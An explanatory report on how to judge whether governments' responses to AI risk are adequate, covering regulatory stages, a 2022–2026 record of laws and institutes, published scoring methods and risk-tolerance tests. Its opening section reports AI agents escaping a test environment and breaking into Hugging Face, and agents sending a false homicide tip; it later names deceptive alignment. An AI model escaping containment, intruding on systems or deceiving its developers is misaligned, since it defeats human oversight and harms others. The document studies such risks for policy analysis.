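# Criteria for judging whether government response to AI risk is adequate

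## The question and the record since late 2022

In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which brought recent progress in artificial intelligence to the attention of the general public. Since then governments have responded to the risks of AI with statutes, executive orders, testing institutes, summit declarations and agreements with the companies that build the systems. Some observers think governments have done far too little, some think they have done about what one could expect, and others think they have done too much or regulated the wrong things. Most of what governments did is public knowledge, and the dispute is largely about what to compare it with.

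Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser and little human supervision. Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines it by capability, with no threshold of computing power, and includes specialised models and robots. California law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. At the federal level, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified threshold of hacking ability. The same model can therefore fall under one government's rules and outside another's.

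The main risks are misuse, loss of control and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses a capable model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot readily stop it. Accidents are unintended failures in which the operators could still have switched the system off. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, puts the number of agents above 700. This looks like loss of control. In October, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false homicide tip in Philadelphia, one of several such episodes that Lau, Frame and colleagues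 (2026) list for that month in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The false tip could count as an accident or as loss of control. The classification matters because the usual remedy for accidents is better testing, while the usual remedy for loss of control is a reliable way to shut a system down.

### What "adequate" means

A government response is adequate when it meets a stated standard by a stated date. Without both, the word "adequate" means very little, and two people can disagree about whether a response is adequate while agreeing on all the facts.

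The date determines which version of the response is being judged and when the protection has to be working. On 1 August 2026, for example, companies that offered general-purpose AI models in the European Union had been under legal duties for a year, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to punish a breach. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that from 2 August the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The timing of protection matters because a law whose duties begin in 2028 may be in time for a danger that arrives in 2035, but it cannot help against one that arrives in 2027.

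A government response to AI risk can be too small, too late, aimed at the wrong problem or too heavy, and each concern was raised in 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service, warns that a voluntary review of new models leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. A United Nations scientific panel argued in July that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A former official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), writing in IPS Journal, objected that the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI focused on existential danger and left out the effects on work and inequality. President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced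 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

These failures can occur together. A rule may heavily burden small firms that pose little danger while barely constraining the few companies at the frontier. In that case, critics of over-regulation and people who want more regulation are both partly right.

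Four standards recur in the debate. The first is the severity of the risk, judged by whether society is willing to tolerate the danger that remains after the response. The second is precedent, or how the response compares with what governments did about earlier dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power or new medicines. The third is whether governments have carried out expert recommendations and their own pledges. The fourth is state capacity, or how the response compares with what a government could have done with the staff, expertise, money and legal authority available to it.

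### Announced, adopted, enforced, effective

A headline about a new AI law may refer to a draft, a signature, the day a duty takes effect, or a fine. It helps to keep these four stages apart.

An item counts as announced when a government or legislator has made an intention or a draft public. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI and mandatory risk assessments before new models are released, according to the essay in IPS Journal. That proposal is still at the announced stage, as are most bills in the US Congress. By mid-September 2026, committees had passed 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026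 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

An item is adopted once it has completed its formal procedure: a legislature has passed the law and the executive has signed it, states have signed the declaration, or a ministry has founded the institute. An adopted rule may not apply yet. For example, New York's law on frontier models was adopted in December 2025 but does not apply until January 2027.

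A rule is enforced once an authority uses its powers on the people the rule binds, by demanding information, inspecting, issuing orders or imposing penalties. Institutes and pledges contain nothing to enforce, so the table below lists them as "operating" if people are doing the work.

A government response is effective if the risk is lower than it would have been without the response. Laws and institutes are outputs. Showing the outcome, a lower risk, requires evidence about what would have happened if the government had done nothing. Some published comparisons deliberately do not attempt this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what the policies of seven countries and the EU provide on paper, without estimating enforcement or results. No item in the table is labelled "effective", because the dates and texts of laws cannot show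 whether they reduced the risk.

Items do not always move through the stages in order. A president can revoke an order, and a parliament can postpone duties it has voted for. Companies may change their conduct before any regulator acts, so a rule can lower the risk before anyone enforces it, and a pledge may do some good without enforcement.

A measure's legal force is separate from its stage. A rule is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty for a firm that ignores it. Even a statute may involve little compulsion. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, officials use guidance, information requests and public disclosure instead of penalties on private companies. An American executive order binds federal agencies, but it reaches companies only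 where an existing law gives the president that power. The EU's first harmonised technical standard under the AI Act, on quality management for high-risk systems, is an intermediate case. The EU published its reference in October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that a company may ignore the standard, but one that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

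### The record, November 2022 to December 2026

The first column gives the date each item was signed, founded or held, or began to apply. The last column gives each item's status in October to December 2026.

| Date | Item | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2022 | China issues rules on synthetic media; rules on public generative AI services follow in August 2023 | Binding on service providers | Enforced: providers register services with the internet regulator before public launch |
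| 30 October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Binding on federal agencies; reporting duties for developers of the largest models | Ended: President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on frontier risk, by 28 countries and the EU | None; political declaration | Adopted; summits in Seoul and Paris followed |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute, since February 2025 the AI Security Institute | No power over companies; tests models by agreement | Operating |
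| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, now in its third name | No power over companies; tests models by agreement | Operating |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding | Adopted, in phases: bans apply since February 2025; duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| August 2024 | Illinois amends its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment | Binding on employers | Adopted; applies since 1 January 2026 |
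| 26 December 2024 | South Korea's National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | Binding, with modest fines | Adopted; applies since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin | Binding | Early enforcement, from August 2026 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Binding, with civil penalties | Adopted; applies since 1 January 2026 |
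| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act on frontier models | Binding, with civil penalties | Adopted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| 2 June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | Binding on federal agencies; voluntary for companies | Adopted; access framework due by 1 August 2026 |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first report of the UN scientific panel | None | Operating; next session May 2027 |
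| 2 August 2026 | European Commission gains powers over general-purpose AI models | Binding; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Early enforcement: requests for information |
| 25 September 2026 | United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue | None; political understanding | Announced |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six companies | None; voluntary commitments | Adopted; no agency supervises it |
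| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images | Binding; fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Adopted; just begun to apply |

### Where the American items stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 started much of the federal response to AI risk. By July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the new AI Safety Institute had issued guidelines on how developers can prevent misuse of their models, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had published final frameworks on generative AI. Because these documents were guidance, the revocation of the order in January 2025 did not end anyone's compliance with them. NIST still maintains its voluntary risk framework. A July 2025 plan set the new direction with more than 90 actions, mostly on innovation,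 infrastructure and government adoption. In December 2025 President Trump signed the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which targets the growing number of state AI laws.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, returned federal attention to frontier models themselves, though with a narrower focus on cybersecurity. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides using a classified threshold. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary for developers, and a clause in the order bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order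 relies on existing appropriations. One policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners.

Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the order's access window would connect with the former AI Safety Institute's testing agreements or run beside them. Those agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added in May 2026. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) gives the background to the latest change, reporting that on 29 September the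 president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the institute's mission has changed along with its name.

The president signed the one-page Accord of 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the findings of both the team and the auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories left open what auditors must test and who they will be, and that the text provides for no penalties. A few days later the president created a Super Intelligence Force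 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

Federal officials used compulsory powers in 2026, but under laws that are not about frontier AI. Lau and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on their security incidents and safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, whereas the scheme in the June order is voluntary. On 16 October, NIST's institute and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test agents.

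Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Several bills were in circulation, some of them bipartisan, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. The best known bill is the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic author was rewriting it in November to override only state laws less strict than the act, and that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 while Trump remains president, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites this as a reason the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

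That leaves the states as the source of binding rules. California's statute requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's lawmakers adopted similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline. The Illinois amendment addresses a different harm, discrimination by the software employers use in hiring and management, so a count of "AI laws" mixes very different targets. Congress could override the state laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have displaced parts of state law, including California's act. After criticism from safety advocates, the company said it would revise that language.

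### Where the European, Asian and international items stand

The EU has the most stages in the table. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI models, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Among other things, the Office asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models already on the market. In early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's escapes. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

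The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, and that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission had sent only requests for information.

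Legislators delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, but they also added a ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps under a separate law on online platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

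The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on its existing sector regulators, with the AI Security Institute as its main addition. South Korea, by contrast, has a single statute that both promotes the industry and imposes duties on companies. China regulates by type of service, and it published its rules on synthetic media days before ChatGPT's release. It has also begun to build its own international institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would tentatively be based in Shanghai.

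International responses have mostly been forums. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, concentrated on frontier risk. Companies added voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. The UN process is broader, and all 193 member states could take part in its Global Dialogue in Geneva. In more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN's scientific panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, has a three-year remit. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May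 2027.

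## Grading what is on paper: published scoring methods and their limits

Judging a government's response from a list of its laws, orders and institutes requires deciding how much each item should count. An evaluator has to weigh a vague but binding duty against a detailed voluntary guideline, and decide whether a strong law on one risk makes up for the lack of any policy on another. Several groups published scoring methods in 2026 that settle these questions in different ways. They mostly grade documents, so a high score mainly reflects how much a government has put in writing.

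### Scoring a whole portfolio

Prabhakar and colleagues grade a portfolio, meaning all the official instruments a country had adopted by a stated date. The evaluator lists every law, strategy, budget commitment and piece of official guidance, with its date and legal status, and freezes the list before scoring. This prevents the evaluator from mixing a repealed rule with its replacement, or from adding a favourable document after seeing a weak result. The date matters a great deal for the United States, because a portfolio frozen in December 2024 contains President Biden's executive order on AI and one frozen two months later does not. Scope matters too, because a US portfolio excludes state law unless the evaluator declares otherwise, and so omits the frontier AI statutes of California and New York.

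The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility (whether institutions can carry the policy out), scope, the rights of affected people, and socioeconomic impact. Each criterion divides into sub-criteria. For each of these the evaluator gives a score from 1 to 5 and cites the provision that supports it:

- 1: a defined search finds no relevant provision.
- 2: the government acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment and names nobody responsible.
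- 3: there is a concrete provision, with gaps in its scope or authority.
- 4: clear provisions cover most of what the evaluator is looking for.
- 5: the provisions also specify in detail who acts and how, with review and enforcement where the item needs them.

If an evaluator searches and still cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because an agency has not published its guidance or no reliable translation is available, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1, so that the country does not lose marks for missing information. The evaluator then leaves the item out of the average and reports what share of the items received a score.

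The overall score is a weighted average taken in three steps:

$$S = \sum_{c=1}^{5} w_c \sum_{j} w_{j|c} \sum_{k} w_{k|cj}\, s_{cjk}$$

Here $s_{cjk}$ is the score for sub-criterion $k$ of criterion $j$ in category $c$, and each $w$ is a weight. By default, each category has a weight of 20%, and the weights within a category or a criterion are equal.

In an example with an invented country, A, the evaluator scores three of the four enforceability sub-criteria 4, 3 and 2 and cannot determine the fourth. The enforceability score is the average of the three known scores, 9/3 = 3. Scoring the missing item 1 by mistake would have lowered the average to 2.5. The other five feasibility criteria score 4, 3, 2, 2 and 4, so the category score is 18/6 = 3.0. The table compares A with a second invented country, B.

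| Category | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Feasibility | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Scope | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Rights | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Socioeconomic impact | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Total, equal weights | 3.40 | 3.20 |
| Total, 40% on safety and 15% on each other category | 3.05 | 3.40 |

A leads under equal weights because it scores well on rights and economic policy, but B leads when safety counts for more. Neither set of weights is an empirical finding. Prabhakar and colleagues let evaluators choose their own weights if they declare them before scoring and also report the result under the default weights.

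The default weights also give legal force almost no influence on the total. In Prabhakar and colleagues' illustration, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each score 5 for legal force, and Singapore's non-binding framework scores 2. Legal force is listed fourth among the sub-criteria of enforceability, which is one of six criteria in a category worth 20%, so its share of the total is at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120. The three-point gap between the EU and Singapore therefore moves the overall score by no more than 0.025. Anyone who thinks binding force is central to adequacy would do better to use the score for legal force than the total. Prabhakar and colleagues advise starting with the category results. They also concede that the five levels are only an ordering, so an average that treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5 is a convenience.

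So far, the paper offers a method and gives only the legal-force scores, as an example. It does not rank the seven countries and the EU. By its own account, the method will probably favour whatever is well documented. An institution that works well without detailed published rules may score too low, and a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces may score too high.

### Sorting countries into tiers

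The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 grades 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions. The grades are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. For each indicator, the report places the country in one of five tiers, S, A, B, C or D, depending on which combination of facts is true. Countries in S or A have what the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". Facts about laws and institutions are as of 31 August 2026, and records of action go back to January 2024. The report does not add the tiers up into country totals.

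A fixed rule leaves less to the grader's judgment than a five-point scale, but it can still set a low bar. For the indicator on laws, Tier S requires, among other things, a cross-sector AI law in force, mandatory duties for general-purpose models and at least one penalty or ban on a specific AI product. Tier A requires one item from a list of six kinds of legislation, plus one investigation, regulatory meeting or penalty. A bill submitted to the legislature counts as an item on the list. A country with a pending bill and one open investigation of a chatbot can therefore share Tier A with a country that has a binding law in force and has fined companies.

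For each dimension, the table shows the share of assessments in the top two tiers and the indicators on which the most and the fewest countries reached those tiers.

| Dimension | Share in Tier S or A | Most countries | Fewest countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24) | Governing bodies, resources and the state's own use of AI (7) |
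| Risk monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting risk signals (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
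| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries score highest on measures a ministry can meet by publishing a document or sending a delegation, and lowest on those that require someone to report a failure or stop a system from running. The 13 high-income countries have higher overall readiness than the other 11.

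Several features of the method affect these percentages. One EU regulation can raise three of the 24 entries, because it counts separately for France, Germany and Italy. A country can reach Tier A on deployment controls only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country that has had no occasion to do so cannot reach it. A "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they listed. Under the method of Prabhakar and colleagues, some of those answers would be "not scorable", so part of the low share for incident reporting may reflect gaps in what governments publish.

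The authorship matters too, because China is one of the countries graded. The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute led the programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as two members of SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades AI companies. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any official position. It gives no country totals, which leaves little room to favour a country in the final scoring, but the choice of indicators leaves some. The indicator on deployment controls, for example, gives credit for filing requirements of the kind China imposes on generative AI services.

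### Averaging over instruments

A third approach scores individual instruments instead of countries. In 2026 an individual analyst posted a matrix of 21 instruments against 29 risks on an online forum. The instruments range from the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A cell scores 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk, 1 if it mentions it without operative provisions, 2 if it contains specific provisions, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back those provisions. The mean across all 609 cells is 0.64 out of 3. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight areas, 58% of the resulting 168 cells scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2, and 2% scored 3. That 2% is about three cells, nearly all of them from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

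The mean score of 0.64 across instruments cannot show that government response is grossly inadequate. If a legislature passed a law with enforceable provisions against all 29 risks, the matrix would gain a row of 3s and the mean would rise from 0.64 to 0.75. If governments instead issued 21 declarations with no content, the mean would fall to 0.32, although nobody would be less safe. People are protected by the strongest rules that apply to the developer in question, and a weak document does not reduce the protection a strong law provides.

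It would be more sensible to take one jurisdiction at a time and record, for each risk, the highest score among the instruments in force there. The result would still be rough, because several partial rules may together cover a risk that none covers alone. The analyst also states that a 3 reflects an intention to enforce, not whether enforcement works.

The company policies raise a separate problem. They score highest for technical safety, with Anthropic's and DeepMind's policies each averaging 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the EU AI Act. But each covers only one company, which can rewrite it. Without those two rows, the average for alignment and control falls from 1.04 to about 0.9. Anyone judging governments should probably leave them out, although some laws now refer to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*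 that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Many of the commitments use phrases like "may consider", which are hard to breach. California should therefore be scored on its statute, with a lower score because the commitments it enforces are vague.

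The analyst also found eleven risks with almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments, a result that holds up better against these objections than the mean does. These risks include monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and coordination between countries during an AI emergency. Where no instrument addresses a risk, there is no strong law to make up for the weak ones. A single 3 among 21 rows averages only 0.14, however, so one would still have to check the individual cells. General laws outside the matrix may also reach some of these risks. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas of October 2026 are an example.

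### Whether two graders would agree

A grade is of little use if a second competent person, with the same documents and the same rubric, would give a different one. The simple test is the share of items on which two graders give the same score, and it is misleading when most scores are alike. If two people filled in the forum matrix at random, each using 58% zeros, 30% ones, 10% twos and 2% threes, they would still agree on about 44% of the cells (0.58² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.02²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

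$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Two graders who matched on 80% of the cells would have a kappa of about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend a weighted version for their scale, which counts 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. They want graders to score separately, compute kappa before any discussion, and keep the original scores. Nobody has yet applied their rubric to complete portfolios, so no kappa exists for it. A single analyst scored the forum matrix, but published the excerpts and reasoning and invited corrections.

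When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. This improves consistency, but the final scores do not show how far apart the graders were at the start. The team acknowledges that reasonable people could differ over whether a passage "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%) addresses a criterion. It also discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

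Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while a separate scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to scope. They graded only the text of each framework, and Meta's text has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring after release. Other graders also count published safety research and the documentation released with each model. Both rankings may be sound, and more careful grading would not make them agree. National scores can diverge in the same way, because one evaluator may grade the statutes while another counts the budget and staff of the testing institute.

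### Whether paper grades predict performance

Nobody can yet check an AI governance score against outcomes, but public health has a precedent. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, graded 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 began around the same time, and both countries had many deaths in the first year.

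The Global Health Security index did badly in early tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared two gradings of preparedness, the index and a review process run through the World Health Organization, with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Higher scores were expected to go with fewer deaths, so a good predictor would have had a correlation close to −1. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the review process, although the two gradings correlated with each other at 0.82. Another early study, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached the conclusion in its title for the mostly rich members of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the index found that it had failed.

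Raw death counts were a poor measure, however. A well-prepared country tests more people and so attributes more deaths to the virus. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and many of them had outbreaks earlier. The result also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates over time in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

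Later work corrected for these distortions one at a time. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* measured how death rates changed with each 10% increase in the index, 300 days after a country's first reported case and with national income held constant. With deaths as reported, each increase was associated with slightly more deaths (a ratio of 1.03). After adjustment for under-reporting, it was associated with fewer deaths (0.93), and after adjustment for age as well, the ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.00. The adjusted effect is modest, and the interval just reaches 1, the value for no effect.

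*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) instead used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and adjusted for age and under-reporting. According to NTI's summary, *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality*, the pandemic was clearly less deadly in countries that rank high on the index. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, helped to create the index, and the GHS Index website lists NTI staff among the researchers, which is a reason to look for confirmation from people with no stake in the index.

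*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers partial confirmation. The study projected expected deaths from 2015–2019 trends for 59 countries with complete monthly death records, then compared each country's excess deaths with its score in the index's 2021 edition. Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, though not reliably afterwards. But advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index, while emerging economies averaged 47.4 and had more excess deaths. Within either group, the link weakened and in most years was not statistically significant. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor among countries of similar wealth. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real but modest effect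 harder to detect, so the weaker link within groups is compatible with the ratio of 0.90 above.

Only two of the index's six parts, early detection and the "risk environment", were significantly associated with mortality in 2021. The risk environment describes a country's general conditions more than its pandemic policy. The parts that graded prevention, response, health systems and compliance with norms added very little. According to PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. Islands could keep the virus out at the border, a capacity that the index measured poorly.

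Together, the studies suggest that paper grades carried some information about average performance, much of it information about wealth, but were little help in predicting how any one country at the top would do. A country's AI governance tier deserves at most that much trust, and there are reasons to give it less. The World Internet Conference's tiers also rise with income. The counting problem is likely to recur, because a government that requires companies to report incidents will appear to have more of them, and only six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for such reports. The sample is also small. Epidemiologists could compare deaths in dozens of countries, but a handful of companies in very few countries build the most advanced models, and the government that matters most for a given model is usually the one with power over its developer.

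## Scoring against the severity of the risk

Grading a government's documents does not account for how dangerous AI is. Depending on the size of the danger, a country with thorough rules may have done too little, or one with few rules may have done enough. Judging a response by the severity of the risk requires estimating the danger and deciding how much of it the government should have removed.

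Two tests score a government's response against the severity of the risk, and they can give opposite results. The residual-risk test compares the risk that remains after the response with a level society has declared tolerable. The cost-benefit test checks whether the government has taken every measure that is worth its cost.

### Tolerable risk and worthwhile measures

Regulators of older hazards have put numbers on what they will tolerate.

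| Who is at risk | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Workers in Britain | Unacceptable above 1 death a year per 1,000 people |
| The British public | Unacceptable above 1 death a year per 10,000 people |
| Anyone in Britain | Broadly acceptable below 1 death a year per million people |
| People living near a US nuclear plant | Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents |
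| Passengers on a large airliner | Less than one catastrophic system failure per billion flight hours |

The British system combines the two tests. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions, an approach it set out for nuclear power stations in 1992. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major industrial hazards, describes one region as unacceptable, one as broadly acceptable, and one between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. There, an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

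The British government has not defined an acceptable level of AI risk, so anyone applying the residual-risk test has to borrow one. The limit for the British public is a reasonable choice. Estimates of the risk come from forecasting exercises, such as a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record in forecasting other events, put it at 0.38% (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

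Spread over 78 years, the 3% median is about 1 in 2,600 a year, roughly four times the British limit. The superforecasters' median is about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit but about 50 times the level that counts as broadly acceptable. If the danger is concentrated in a short period, these averages understate the risk in the worst years.

A limit for individual risk may be too lenient for a disaster that kills everyone at once. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its expected frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A limit for billions of deaths would presumably be far stricter, and even the superforecasters' estimate would exceed it. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives extra weight to hazards that could affect future generations. It also describes how public concern led Britain to introduce licences for commercial adventure activities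 after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, although few people had died in such activities before.

Suppose AI carries a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, and a government adopts every measure that costs less than $10 million per death prevented. The risk falls to 1 in 2,000, and the cheapest remaining measure costs $50 million per death prevented. The government has passed the cost-benefit test, but the remaining risk is five times the British limit for the public. The British framework then requires regulators to consider banning the activity if its benefits cannot justify the risk.

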